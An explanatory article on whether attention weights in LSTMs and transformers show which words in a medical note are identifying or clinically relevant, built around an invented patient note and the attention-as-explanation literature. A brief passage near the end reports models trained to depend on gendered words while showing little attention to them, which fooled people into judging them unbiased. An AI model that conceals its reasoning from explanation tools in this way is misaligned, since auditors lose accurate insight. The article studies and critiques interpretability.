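# Do attention weights show which words in a text are sensitive?

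## What attention weights are and what makes a word sensitive

An attention weight is a number between 0 and 1 that a language model computes while it reads a text. It sets how much one position in the text contributes when the model updates its internal record of another position. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network built around this operation. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced transformers in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) and suggested that, as a side benefit, attention might make models easier to interpret. The weights are easy to extract and to match to words, so people often shade the heavily weighted words in a text and read the resulting heatmap as a picture of what was important to the model.

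With medical text the reading tends to go further. A dark word looks clinically relevant, and a pale one looks like a word the model ignored. If the pale words include the patient's name, the heatmap seems to show that the model protects privacy. Each of those steps is an inference, and an invented clinical note gives them something to work on:

> Mr Okafor, 71, a retired lighthouse keeper, seen at Harbour Clinic on 3 March with chest pain; troponin raised.

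Troponin is a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood, so a cardiologist would probably look at the last two words first.

### How a model computes a weight

The model first splits the note into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. A rare surname like "Okafor" may well become two tokens. Each token starts out as a vector, a list of numbers, and every layer of the network replaces that vector with a new one. A token's hidden state at a given layer is the vector that layer produces for it.

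Within a layer, several attention heads work in parallel. Each head multiplies every hidden state by three matrices that it learned in training, and so gets three shorter vectors per position: a query, a key and a value. To update the position of "raised", the head takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of every position in the note. It divides these scores by √d, where d is the length of a key vector, and passes them through the softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into positive shares that sum to 1. Those shares are the attention weights. The head's output for "raised" is then the sum of all the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. With the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of three matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation is

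$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{output} = AV$$

Row i of A holds the weights the head uses to update position i, and column j holds the weights on position j.

The division by √d affects how peaked the weights are. If the components of a query and a key are independent with variance 1, their dot product has variance d. At d = 64, the value Vaswani and colleagues used, typical scores without the division would have a magnitude of around 8. After softmax, almost all the weight would go to one position, and training would stall because the gradients would become tiny.

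Suppose the note had only four tokens to attend to, with scaled scores of 2 for "troponin", 1 for "pain" and 0 each for "Okafor" and "March". Softmax converts these scores into weights of about 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08. The name "Okafor" receives some weight despite its score of 0 because softmax never returns exactly zero.

In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) call attention naturally interpretable because a weight has a clear meaning: how much a word counts in computing the next representation of the current word. That is right, but the meaning covers only one update by one head. Before the next layer, the transformer also adds each position's previous hidden state back in (a residual connection) and then runs every position through a further small network.

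### Why no word has a single weight

The phrase "the attention on a word" fits an older design much better, because each word gets only one weight. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mostly studied classifiers that read a text with a recurrent network, which goes through the words in order and produces one hidden state per word. A single attention layer scores those states, and softmax turns the scores into weights. A final layer then makes its prediction from the weighted sum of the states, so the words can affect the prediction only through that sum. Two of the tasks used hospital discharge summaries. One was to predict whether a summary carried the billing code for diabetes, and the other was to predict whether a patient's anemia was acute or chronic. The diabetes summaries averaged 1,858 tokens, so the classifier produced an average of 1,858 weights per summary.

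A transformer has no such bottleneck. The base version of BERT, the model Clark and colleagues examined, has 12 layers of 12 heads, so 144 sets of weights. If the Okafor note comes to 30 tokens, each head produces a 30-by-30 table, for a total of 129,600 weights in a single reading. Of these, 4,320 fall on any given token, and anyone shading the text by attention has to combine them into one shade of grey.

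This difference affects how far older findings carry over. Bastings and Filippova (2020) point out in *The elephant in the interpretability room* that the debate over attention as explanation mostly concerned recurrent classifiers with one attention mechanism. Bibal, Cardon and colleagues surveyed that debate in *Is Attention Explanation?* and found only a few works that dealt with models with multiple attention heads.

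Boiling the weights down takes several decisions, and most of them are invisible in the finished picture.

Averaging attention weights over heads can produce a pattern that no single head has. If a second head reversed the invented scores above, giving "Okafor" 0.61 and "troponin" 0.08, the average for both words would be 0.35. *GMAR* (2025), a study of transformers that process images, objects to equal averaging because heads have distinct roles and the mean dilutes the informative ones.

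A heatmap can show the row of attention weights for one position, or it can sum each token's column over all positions. In models that generate text, masking stops a position from attending to anything after it, so more positions can attend to early tokens than to late ones. In a 30-token text, a head that spread its attention evenly over the available tokens would give the second token a column total of about 3.0 and the twenty-ninth about 0.07. Clinical notes often begin with the patient's name, so a dark "Okafor" on a column-sum heatmap may reflect little more than the name's early position.

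Words that are split into pieces also need a rule for combining the pieces' weights. Clark and colleagues sum the weights when a split word receives attention and average them when it gives attention, so the attention each word gives still sums to 1. Summing seems the natural rule, though it gives a name split into four pieces four chances to receive weight. About 8% of the words in their data were split.

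BERT places a marker token at the start of the input and a separator marker at the end of each text. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a review of research on the model, reports that many studies leave these markers out. Clark and colleagues found that more than half of all attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to the separator. Dropping it and rescaling the rest to sum to 1 would more than double the average word's share in those layers.

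Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection*, compare three common recipes. The simplest takes the last layer and reads off the row for the start marker, whose hidden state feeds the classifier. It ignores all earlier layers. Attention rollout tries to include them. At each layer it averages the heads into one matrix Ā and mixes that half and half with the identity matrix I, to stand in for the residual connection:

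$$\tilde{A} = 0.5\,\bar{A} + 0.5\,I$$

Multiplying these matrices across the layers estimates how much of each input token reaches each final position. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats the result as a description of how information spreads through attention, not as the exact evolution of the hidden states. The remaining method, gradient-weighted attention, is an attribution method that uses attention as one of its inputs. It multiplies each last-layer weight by the gradient of the model's output with respect to that weight, so a large weight gets a low score if it makes no difference to the prediction. The products can be negative and no longer sum to 1.

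The recipes give different results in practice. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, plotted raw attention, rollout and a related method, attention flow, for the same sentences. Only the patterns from rollout and flow grew more distinctive in the upper layers. Chen and colleagues scored their three recipes by how well each ranked the words that experts had marked as biased in news sentences, and no recipe was best across the BERT and RoBERTa models they tried. So a statement such as "the model pays little attention to names" is incomplete without an account of which heads, layers and positions were used, and how.

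### Four things "sensitive" can mean

"Sensitive" is also ambiguous. A word in a medical note can be sensitive because it identifies the patient, helps to identify the patient, or reveals something private, or, in a looser usage, because the diagnosis depends on it.

*The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* (Pilán, Øvrelid and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three of these. A direct identifier is unique to one person, such as a full name or a medical record number. A quasi-identifier does not single anyone out alone but may do so in combination with others, if an outsider could plausibly know it. A confidential attribute is a fact whose disclosure could harm the person or invite discrimination, such as a health condition or a political opinion. Clinical relevance differs from these because it depends on the task. In the table below, the task is to work out the cause of the chest pain.

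| Phrase | Does it identify him? | Is it a private fact? | Is it clinically relevant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mr Okafor | Direct identifier | No | No, apart from the sex that "Mr" gives away |
| 71 | Quasi-identifier | Hardly | Yes, heart disease is commoner with age |
| a retired lighthouse keeper | Quasi-identifier, and a strong one | Hardly | Very little |
| seen at Harbour Clinic | Quasi-identifier | Slightly: he sought care | No |
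| on 3 March | Quasi-identifier | Hardly | Only beside other dated results |
| chest pain | Seldom, since few outsiders know | Yes | Yes |
| troponin raised | Seldom, since few outsiders know | Yes | Yes, most of all |

Some of these entries are debatable. A title and surname fall short of a full name, and many people are called Okafor, but this is the closest thing in the note to a direct identifier. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) lists names first among the details a hospital must remove under its checklist for de-identifying records. Under the same checklist, the hospital can keep an age of 71, because only ages over 89 must be removed, but it must remove the day and month of a visit. Pilán and colleagues argue that such dates are a concern because third parties can be expected to know when somebody went into hospital, though not when he went to the grocery store.

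No list of standard identifiers would include the occupation "lighthouse keeper", but it may narrow down who the person is more than anything else in the note except the name. HHS gives a similar example of a patient recorded as a former president of the state university. Almost any further detail, such as an age, would identify that patient. Ordinary details can also identify people when combined. *Neural Text Sanitization with Privacy Risk Indicators* (Papadopoulou, Lison and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that gender, date of birth and zip code together single out at least 63% of the US population.

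Most identifying content is inconspicuous in this way. Twelve law students annotated 1,268 European human rights judgments for Pilán and colleagues, marking 155,006 mentions of personal information. They labelled 4.4% as direct identifiers and 63% as quasi-identifiers, while 3.4% were confidential. Court cases contain more biography than clinic notes, so these proportions may not hold for clinic notes. But a test limited to names would miss most of what the annotators thought worth masking. The annotators also often disagreed. Their agreement on the type of identifier, measured on exact phrases and corrected for chance, was 0.46, where 1 is perfect. Some of this disagreement is legitimate, because there is often more than one way to break an identifying combination. Deleting the mention of the lighthouse, for example, makes "71" nearly harmless, even though the token itself is unchanged.

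This makes it difficult to infer identifiability from attention weights. Each weight applies to a single position, but quasi-identifiers identify people in combination. How identifying a combination is depends on how many other people fit the description and what outsiders know about them, and the attention formula includes neither factor. If weights do track identifying words, the model must have learned the association from its training data.

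A text can also reveal private facts about people without identifying them. Suppose a clinic releases its notes without names, and every 71-year-old man seen that day had raised troponin. A neighbour who knows that Mr Okafor was one of these men learns his result without working out which note is his. Pilán and colleagues call this attribute disclosure, as opposed to identity disclosure.

The row for "71" shows why the four meanings need separate tests. The age helps both to identify the patient and to diagnose him. A model might give it a high weight because age is useful for diagnosis, but an observer cannot tell from the weight alone which property of the word is responsible.

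### Looking right and being right

People can also mistake a convincing heatmap for an accurate one. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning behind the model's prediction. An explanation can have either property without the other. Suppose Harbour Clinic mostly treats heart patients, and a model has learned to predict heart attacks from the clinic's name. A heatmap that highlighted "troponin" would convince a cardiologist but misrepresent how the model made its prediction. If the heatmap highlighted "Harbour Clinic" instead, it would look like a mistake to the cardiologist even though it was faithful.

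Jacovi and Goldberg use an imaginary system to show how badly a user test of faithfulness can mislead. The system's heatmap highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People who use it make better decisions because they distrust answers that come with silly-looking heatmaps, yet the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness. They also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since every explanation simplifies the model and some input will always reveal a difference between the two.

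A heatmap may agree with experts because developers trained the model to produce that agreement. Chen and colleagues deliberately altered how plausible their models' explanations were by adding a training penalty that grew as the attention weights departed from the words the experts had highlighted. Accuracy changed only modestly, rising for some models and falling slightly for others.

Intervention can establish faithfulness. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, a review of work on attention heads, Kadem and Zheng (2026) argue that looking at weights yields correlations, and that a causal claim requires changing something in the model and observing the output. One can delete "Harbour Clinic" from the note, or switch off a head, and see whether the predicted diagnosis changes.

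### The claims behind the heatmap

Someone who concludes from a heatmap of the Okafor note that the model attends to the medicine and leaves the man alone is relying on some or all of these claims:

- A high attention weight on a word means that the word drove the model's output. Jain and Wallace identified this as the unstated assumption behind most attention heatmaps, and their attack on it in 2019 began a long dispute.
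- A high weight means that the word is clinically relevant.
- A high weight means that the word identifies somebody.
- A low weight means that the model neither used the word nor kept it.

One of these claims can be true while another is false. A model might rely on exactly the words it weights most, and those words might still have no clinical value, as with the clinic's name. The claim about low weights doesn't follow from the one about high weights either, because words with low weights may have mattered even if those with high weights did. The claim about low weights also covers both whether the model used "Okafor" to produce a particular output and whether it kept "Okafor", which depends on what the hidden states still carry after the reading and, if the note was part of the training data, on what the model can later reproduce.

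## Does a high attention weight show that a word drove the prediction?

If attention weights explain a prediction, they should roughly agree with other measures of how much each word matters, and different weights should have led to a different prediction. Jain and Wallace tested both expectations on their recurrent classifiers. These classifiers use a single weighted sum, which is the setting where a heatmap of the weights is most likely to explain the prediction.

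### Attention compared with deletion and gradients

The most direct alternative to attention is a leave-one-out score, which measures how far the prediction moves when the model is rerun without a given word. A gradient score measures how steeply the output changes in response to a very small change in the word's input vector. Jain and Wallace computed both scores for every word, holding the attention weights fixed when they took gradients.

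Their main model was a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text forwards and backwards, so the hidden state at any word can include information from the whole text. For comparison, they also trained a simple encoder that processes each word on its own. They compared rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two measures order the same way minus the share they order differently. A τ of 1 means the measures agree perfectly, and 0 means they agree no more than chance. At 0.4, they agree on 70% of pairs.

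The table gives the average τ between attention and each score. A range covers the two classes of a task.

| Task | Gradient, LSTM | Leave-one-out, LSTM | Gradient, simple encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summaries with the diabetes code | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Discharge summaries without it | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Acute anemia | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Chronic anemia | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
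| Film reviews, good or bad | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| News, world or business | 0.35–0.42 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.75–0.77 |
| Newsgroup posts, baseball or hockey | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

The hospital tasks have some of the highest correlations in the LSTM columns, though still far below 1. The correlation was statistically significant for nearly every discharge summary, but in texts of about 2,000 words even a weak correlation is significant. Gradients and leave-one-out scores usually correlated with each other much more strongly than either did with attention, by more than 0.2 on average.

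The last column suggests that the problem comes from the encoder mixing information between words. When the encoder keeps words separate, attention tracks the gradients fairly well. In the LSTM, the hidden state at "raised" also contains some information from "troponin" and the rest of the note. The attention weight applies to that mixed state, but the heatmap shows it on "raised" alone.

Kendall's τ counts every pair of words equally, so it may understate how well attention picks out the important ones. A summary of 1,858 tokens contains about 1.7 million pairs, and if only five words matter, about 0.5% of the pairs include one of them. A heatmap could rank those five words highest and still get a poor τ because of how it ordered the rest. Jain and Wallace concede that attention might agree with the other scores on the top few words. They argue, however, that noise from irrelevant words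 should have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out just as much, and it didn't. This answers only part of the objection, because gradients and leave-one-out both measure the effect of changing the input and might order the unimportant words similarly for that reason.

These results are of limited use for judging words that identify a person, because Jain and Wallace replaced every word containing a digit with the same token, "qqq", and every word outside the vocabulary with a single unknown-word token. In the Okafor note, "71" and "3" would both have become "qqq", and the surname might well have been replaced too. The experiments therefore don't show how a model weighs one age, date or record number against another.

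### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace tested whether different attention weights would have changed a model's prediction. They kept each trained model's hidden states and output layer and replaced only the attention weights, first by shuffling them among the words 100 times per text. In one film review, the LSTM put heavy weight on "waste" and gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive. Shuffling the weights changed that probability by a median of 0.006.

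For each text, they also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the classifier's prediction by no more than 0.01. For the film review, the classifier again predicted 0.01 with weights that favoured "was" over "waste". They measured the difference between two sets of weights by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical sets to about 0.69 for sets with no overlap. For many texts, the search found weights whose divergence from the originals was close to the maximum.

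Diabetes was the main exception. When the model predicted diabetes, shuffling the weights usually changed the prediction a lot, and the search failed to find very different weights that preserved it. When the model predicted no diabetes, very different weights were easy to find. Jain and Wallace conjecture that a few words are highly reliable signs of diabetes, and that the prediction changes sharply if the model gives them too little weight.

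The arithmetic of the output layer makes this easy to see. Write α for the attention weight on a position, h for its hidden state and θ for the weights of the output layer. For a yes-or-no task, the prediction is

$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\sum_t \alpha_t s_t\Big), \qquad s_t = \theta \cdot h_t$$

where σ turns any number into a probability. Each position t thus has a score of its own, s, and the model averages those scores using the attention weights.

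Suppose one word in a discharge summary scores 20 and has a weight of 0.3, while every other word scores −3. The average is 0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 3 = 3.9, which σ turns into a probability of 0.98. A shuffle will almost certainly move the 0.3 to another word. The average then falls to about −3 and the probability to 0.05. In a summary with no sign of diabetes, every word might score −3, so the average would be −3 whatever the weights are. The film review would behave the same way if the LSTM had encoded the negative sentiment in all the hidden states. Sun and Lu, whose work Bibal and colleagues review, also use a separate score for each word to explain why predictions can stay the same when weights change.

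A heatmap shows each word's attention weight α but not its score s. A word that looks dark because its weight is large contributes almost nothing to the prediction if its score is near zero, and pushes the prediction down if its score is negative.

### Removing the heaviest weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested whether attention weights correctly rank the hidden states, leaving aside how well those states match the words. This should be an easier test to pass. In trained classifiers, they set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1 and ran the output layer again. They tested 24 models, using six designs on each of four datasets. One dataset contained questions sorted by topic, and the other three contained reviews sorted by rating.

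Half the designs were hierarchical, with one attention layer over the words of each sentence and another over the sentences. In these designs, Serrano and Smith altered only the sentence weights. In the recurrent version trained on Yahoo questions, zeroing the heaviest sentence weight changed the predicted topic for 9.2% of questions, while zeroing a random other weight changed it for 1.8%. So the heaviest weight does carry information. But for nearly 90% of questions neither removal changed the topic, even though the sentence attention in most of these models covered ten or fewer sentences. One reason is that several sentences in a question about sport may each be enough to indicate its topic.

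They then removed attention weights from highest to lowest until the decision flipped. If attention ranks importance well, removing a few should be enough. They repeated this in random order and in order of the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight. The attention order generally needed fewer removals than the random order but more than the gradient order. In 10 of the 16 models whose encoders mix in context, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order for more than half the test documents. In all 16, it needed fewer at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more.

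Attention was the least reliable guide to importance in recurrent models that weigh every word of a document directly. Their decisions often stayed the same after a large share of the words had been removed, including all the heavily weighted ones, so the words shown as pale in a heatmap could be enough to sustain the prediction. When the encoder combined each word only with its close neighbours, decisions changed after far fewer removals. With no encoder, they changed after very few, and attention ranked importance about as well as gradients or better. This fits the pattern in Jain and Wallace's τ values, where attention weights are less informative about individual words the more an encoder mixes words together.

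Attention's one advantage over the gradients was that, in 14 of the 24 models, removing the single largest attention weight flipped more decisions than removing the single weight with the largest gradient. Serrano and Smith conclude that attention is a noisy predictor of importance and is not fail-safe.

### The reply: attention is not *not* explanation

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but criticized the test that swapped the weights. A trained attention layer computes its weights from the hidden states, and the rest of the model has adapted to them. Replacing those weights separately for every text does not show that any trained model would produce the replacements. It is also unsurprising that such weights exist, because the model reduces an average film review in the data, which has 179 tokens, to one number that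 many different sets of weights can produce.

They offered four tests of their own, using the same kind of LSTM.

Wiegreffe and Pinter retrained the models with every word's weight fixed at the same value. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes task and from 0.938 to 0.899 on the anemia task. It hardly changed on the world-or-business news task (0.964 to 0.960) or the baseball-or-hockey task. They kept the hospital tasks but dropped both news tasks, on the principle that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". This removed the baseball and hockey posts, which had the lowest correlations in Jain and Wallace's table.

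Training starts from random numbers, so two runs on the same data can end with different attention weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models that differed only in the random seed. The weights were surprisingly stable on short film reviews but varied widely on discharge summaries of patients without diabetes, so it is less remarkable that Jain and Wallace found very different weights there. This is an awkward defence of attention, though, because if retraining alone changes which words are highlighted, the highlights are partly due to chance.

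**A whole adversarial model.** Instead of looking for strange weights one text at a time, they trained a second model to imitate the first one's predictions while attending differently. For each text, the training minimised

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

TVD is the distance between the predictions of the adversary (a) and the base model (b). KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the adversary's attention weights are from the base model's. A larger λ puts more emphasis on making the weights different and less on matching the base model's predictions.

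Such models exist. On diabetes, an adversary matched the original F1 of 0.775 with an average Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.41 between the two sets of weights. Pushing the divergence to 0.65 cut F1 to 0.690, below the equal-weights model. The anemia model was easier to imitate, with F1 still at 0.938 at a divergence of 0.58. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the search on individual texts made attention seem much easier to manipulate than it is, but accept that their curves partly support the
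charge. These weights therefore can't be treated as the only true explanation of a prediction.

Finally, they took weights from the LSTM and imposed them on a simple network that processes each word separately. Arbitrary weights shouldn't improve that network's predictions. The table shows the resulting F1 scores.

| Weights imposed on the simple network | Diabetes | Anemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
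|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Weights it learned itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| The LSTM's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| The adversary's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The diabetes column is the most striking. With equal weights, each word of an average summary gets about 0.0005, too little for the few informative words to stand out. The LSTM's weights make them stand out again, but the adversary's mostly don't. On anemia, the adversary's weights work as well as the originals. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this to the high share of positive cases and to the adversary diverging less from the original model than on the other tasks.

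This test shows that the LSTM's attention layer found words that predict the label and that another network can use them. It does not establish faithfulness, which would require showing that the LSTM itself relied on those words for a given patient. The LSTM's other hidden states might have carried the same information.

### Which objections succeed

Attention weights can accurately describe how a model reached its prediction even if different weights would have given the same prediction. Suppose a recurrent model reads "troponin raised" and both hidden states get a score of 3, because each contains information about both words. The weights are 0.9 for "troponin" and 0.1 for "raised". Swapping them leaves the weighted average at 3, but with the original weights, 2.7 of that 3 came through the position of "troponin".

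The swapped weights don't refute the heatmap, but the example doesn't support it either. If we set the weight on "troponin" to zero and rescale, the average is still 3. If "drove the prediction" means that removing a position would have changed the prediction, then neither position drove it alone. Jain raised a similar point in a joint talk with Wiegreffe, *Is "Attention = Explanation"?* (Jain and Wiegreffe, 2023), asking whether attention shows which cause the model used when several may be valid.

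The complaint that pasted-in weights belong to no trained model is also sound for the shuffles and the text-by-text search. It doesn't apply to Wiegreffe and Pinter's own adversaries, which are trained models. These reproduced the original accuracy with substantially different weights on all four tasks the researchers kept.

Gradients are not ground truth, as Jain and Wallace said themselves. Neely and colleagues later compared five established attribution methods and found only slight agreement among them. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) concludes that a test of agreement assumes one of the methods is nearly ideal. It also describes a test in which researchers trained an image classifier on random labels, leaving nothing sensible to explain. Many gradient-based methods still produced convincing outlines of the object, and only two of those tested fully passed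 both this check and a companion one. A low τ between attention and gradients therefore shows that at least one of them measures importance incorrectly, but not which one.

Deletion has a better claim to be the yardstick because it directly tests whether the output would have changed. But if a note mentions the raised troponin twice, deleting either mention may do nothing, and a sentence with a word missing can be unlike anything the model saw in training. Single-word deletions on one model may also tell us little about other models. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) compared the effects of deletions across pairs of language models answering yes-or-no questions. The median agreement was 0.451 for whole sentences and 0.168 for single words, while agreement between the models' attention hardly differed between the two. Some of that gap may reflect real differences between the models, but it is still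 a reason to delete phrases as well as words.

Serrano and Smith's result holds up best against these objections because it doesn't depend on whether gradients are a good measure of importance in general. They used gradients only to propose an order of removal. When that order flipped a decision with fewer removals than the attention order needed, anyone could check that removing the smaller set was enough.

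### What the two sides came to accept

Much of the later work is about when attention is faithful. In their survey, Bibal and colleagues report that the answer varies with the task. Vashishth and colleagues found that altering the weights does little harm to performance when a model classifies a single text, but considerable harm when it must relate one text to another, as in translation or deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Most clinical classification involves a single text. Bibal and colleagues also found no settled way to measure faithfulness, and they criticize researchers for basing their claims on different tasks, models and definitions.

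Some evidence on the hospital tasks supports using attention as an explanation. In *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) used most of Jain and Wallace's datasets, including diabetes and anemia, and estimated how much information each hidden state carried about the model's output. With a bidirectional LSTM and the type of attention used in the original experiments, hidden states with higher weights tended to carry more information. This ranking did not hold where weights were nearly equal, so a slight difference in shading between two highlighted words means little. The results also apply to hidden states, and don't establish how much of each state comes from the word at its position.

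By the time of their joint talk, Jain and Wiegreffe had narrowed their dispute considerably. They agreed that both groups had found adversarial weights, with varying success, and that LSTM attention can be a faithful explanation under conditions that depend on the dataset and the model. They also agreed that researchers must judge faithfulness and plausibility separately, and that faithfulness is hard to evaluate because nobody has the true explanation to compare with. For transformers, they said that attention is no longer very useful for explaining single predictions.

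There is less agreement in the wider literature. Vidhanaarachchi, Nugaliyadde and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting what Attention Mechanisms "Know" in Language Models*, reviewed 191 studies published between 2016 and 2025 and still found conflicting views on whether attention weights are faithful. They sort the studies by whether they visualise attention, probe what linguistic knowledge it encodes, or intervene in the model.

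The first experiments used models that are now old, but interventions on newer ones give a similarly mixed picture. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) defines a word's influence as the effect of removing it, and tests how well attention predicts that effect in language models that write answers to questions. For one model, Phi-3.5-mini, averaging attention over all the heads worked far worse than methods based on removing words. When asked for the length of an American football player's shortest field goal, the model answered correctly, but the average was highest for a seemingly arbitrary token.

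Cohen-Wang and colleagues got good results by learning how much weight to give each attention head. They trained on 2,000 examples and removed random parts of the input 32 times for each, which took 64,000 runs of the model. The weighted combination of heads then predicted the effect of new removals about as well as methods that run many removals for every text. So attention does contain usable evidence of influence, but they needed all those runs to learn how to interpret it.

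Changing the weights can also fail to change behaviour. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) pushed several small language models to attend more to articles, prepositions and punctuation. Attention to those tokens rose by 16% to 24%, but this did not help GPT-2 or a one-billion-parameter Llama model, and it had mixed or harmful effects in two others. Replacing such tokens did damage predictions, however, and in one model replacing prepositions usually did more damage than replacing other words. Dangal and Shakya conclude that these tokens matter because of what their hidden states compute, not how much attention they receive. They confirmed the rise in attention only over short distances, so the lack of an effect over longer ones is weaker evidence.

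### What an auditor can take from a heatmap

Suppose Harbour Clinic sends an auditor a heatmap of the Okafor note from a recurrent classifier, with a weight of 0.61 on "troponin". The auditor, who has no access to the model, can safely conclude that the hidden state at "troponin" received 61% of the weight in the sum that went to the output layer. The auditor doesn't know how much of that state came from other words, whether its score was high, low or negative, or whether the prediction would have stood without it.

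The heatmap is a reasonable guide to which words to test first. In the Yahoo experiment, removing the highest weight was about five times as likely to change the decision as removing a random one. But it still left more than 90% of decisions unchanged, so "the model relied on troponin" would be an unreliable finding about this patient.

The look of an attention map is little help in judging whether a highly weighted word drove the prediction. Jain and Wallace found many texts in which one word had a very large weight, yet shuffling the weights barely changed the prediction. A numerically stable map isn't a guarantee either. *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (2026) tested attention in a detector of fake speech by intervening on the model. Attention matched the measured effects fairly well on one task, with a correlation of 0.62, but on another the correlation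 was −0.28 and not statistically significant, even though the map was stable on both.

Attention maps can be made misleading on purpose. Bibal and colleagues report that Pruthi and colleagues trained models that depended on gendered words but gave them very little attention, and that people who saw the maps wrongly thought the models were unbiased.

To learn more, the auditor needs someone to run the model. One test that takes little compute is to remove the most heavily weighted inputs and then the least heavily weighted ones, and attention weights sometimes pass it. In *CVTA* (2026), a model for predicting irregular time series, masking the three least attended variables had almost no effect on the errors, and the overall results supported reading the weights as faithful. Such a result applies only to the model and data tested, and the diabetes classifier suggests that it may not apply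 to every input even there. That classifier's weights mattered a great deal for patients it classified as diabetic and very little for the others, so the same model can produce an informative heatmap for one patient and a nearly arbitrary one for the next.

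## Why a transformer's weights do not map onto single words

Attention weights were only a rough guide to importance even in the recurrent classifiers, which had one weight per word. In a transformer, there are more reasons why a weight may not reflect a word's importance. The vectors that the weights multiply differ in length, and after the first layer each position holds information from more than one word. Much of the information bypasses attention, and a large part of the weight may go to a token that contributes almost nothing.

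### The vector behind the weight

A head multiplies each value vector by its weight, so a long vector with a small weight can count for more than a short one with a large weight. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore measure the product. Write x for the hidden state at a position and f(x) for the vector the head makes of it, using its value matrix and its output matrix. The head's output for position i is

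$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j)$$

and the contribution of position j is the length of its term, ‖αf(x)‖.

Suppose a head updates one position in the Okafor note with the following invented attention weights. The remaining 0.25 goes to other words.

| Token | Attention weight | Vector length | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separator marker | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| troponin | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 |
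| Okafor | 0.05 | 8 | 0.40 |

The ranking reverses, and the surname that looked palest on the heatmap contributes the most.

Real vectors differ much less in length than these. When BERT-base was run on Wikipedia paragraphs, a typical vector was between 0.78 and 1.22 times the average length for its head, although in the most uneven head the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. So an ordinary word with a weight of 0.20 will usually contribute more than one with a weight of 0.05, but a word with a weight of 0.08 could easily contribute more than one with a weight of 0.10.

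The main exception is the separator, which receives much of BERT's attention. Clark and colleagues guessed that attending to it is a way for a head to do nothing. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the separator contributes little because its vectors are short, and they tend to be shortest where its weights are largest (a rank correlation of −0.69). For ordinary words, weight and length were almost unrelated (−0.06).

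Rarer words had longer vectors (rank correlation 0.75), but rarity was hardly related to attention weight. Raw weights may therefore understate how much rare words contribute, including many surnames. This is less clear for "Okafor", because BERT would probably split the name into pieces that also occur in more common words.

However, a vector's length does not indicate its direction. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions can cancel out, and a long vector may have no effect on the answer if later layers do not use it.

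*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) proves that in longer texts, different attention weights can give a head the same output. Each BERT head reduces a token to 64 numbers. Once a text has more than about 64 tokens, some of the value vectors are combinations of others, so weight can shift between tokens without changing the head's output. With 512 tokens, there are at least 447 independent ways to do this. The 30-token Okafor note is too short to be affected, but most discharge summaries are long enough. Brunner and colleagues subtract the part of the weights that has no effect on the output and call the rest effective attention. In BERT's middle layers, the subtraction removed the peak at the separator. As with the swapped weights of 2019, the existence of alternatives doesn't make the actual weights wrong.

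### Positions that hold mixtures

Like the LSTM, a transformer mixes information from different words, and it does so again at every layer. A head in layer 8 that puts weight on the position labelled "71" may therefore also be using information from "Okafor".

Brunner and colleagues estimated how much of each word remained at its own position in BERT. They measured how sensitive each hidden state was to every input word and calculated each word's share of the total. After one layer, the median share of a position's own word was 30.6%. It fell to 14.4% by layer 6 and 10.7% after the last layer. The texts averaged 58 tokens, so an equal split would have given each token under 2%. In the last two layers, the word at a position was still the largest single contributor in about 70% of cases, and most of the remaining contribution came from close neighbours. In the Okafor note, the surname's neighbours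 are "Mr" and "71".

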